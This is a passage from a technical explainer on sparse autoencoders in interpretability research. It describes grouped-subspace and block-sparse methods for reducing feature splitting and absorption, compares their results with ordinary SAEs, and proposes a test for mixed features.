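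Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how many directions splitting requires. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and its vectors have length t, but only k directions, fewer than d, may be active at once. To keep the error below ε, the number of directions must be at least

C (t / ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough and there is no need to split. For a circle with one active direction, keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 16 evenly spaced directions, even if activations may be negative. Keeping it within 1% takes 158.

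They also prove that the L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the existing ones span the feature. As in the "BOAT" calculation, adding a direction between two axes lowers the penalty for vectors near it. So allowing more active features is not enough to stop splitting under this penalty.

### Learning subspaces instead of directions

To address this, Dalili and Mahdavi make a group of directions the basic unit. Their version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions each. For every token, it keeps the 20 groups with the strongest total activation and sets the others to zero. It doesn't penalise individual activations within an active group, so training doesn't reward dividing a circle into pieces. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within each group.

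They compared this design with three ordinary kinds of SAE that had the same number of directions. The table shows the best ordinary result on each measure:

| | Grouped SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter features fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption for concept families, such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Correct member of the family identified | 86.2% | 68.9% |
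| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Score for how well a description predicts activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Grouping roughly halved absorption, but it made reconstruction slightly worse and the units harder to describe. The groups also affect the model's output. In prompts that called for a month name, removing the subspace of a month group from Mistral-7B's vectors lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace made no difference.

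Fel, Jacobs and colleagues at the company Goodfire developed a similar approach, called block-sparse featurizers, in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). They assume that a vector is the sum of points on a few curved shapes, such as circles and spheres, each in its own small subspace. On artificial data of this kind, the three versions of their method recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This shows that the method works when its assumption holds exactly, as it does in these data, but doesn't show that real networks satisfy the assumption.

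Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in the vision model DINOv3 use two to four dimensions, even when a block has room for 16. Their tests on real networks used only image models, and they expect other kinds of model to need other designs. They also doubt that block sparsity is the right assumption everywhere.

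Neither method has separated meaning from wording in a language model. Fel and colleagues did not study language models. Dalili and Mahdavi tested both textual information, such as first letters, and semantic information, such as families like animals, but they did not test whether a group responds to one and ignores the other. Identifying the right weekday does not test this either, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" differ in both spelling and meaning.

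Grouping might even encourage mixing. A circle of months takes two dimensions and letter case takes one, so a group of six has room for both. Putting both in one group would free another of the 20 active groups for something else. To check, a researcher could give the model "March", "MARCH" and the French "mars" and examine the group's six coordinates. If some rotation splits them into a part that tracks the month and an independent part that tracks letter case, the group holds two features by Engels and colleagues' definition.
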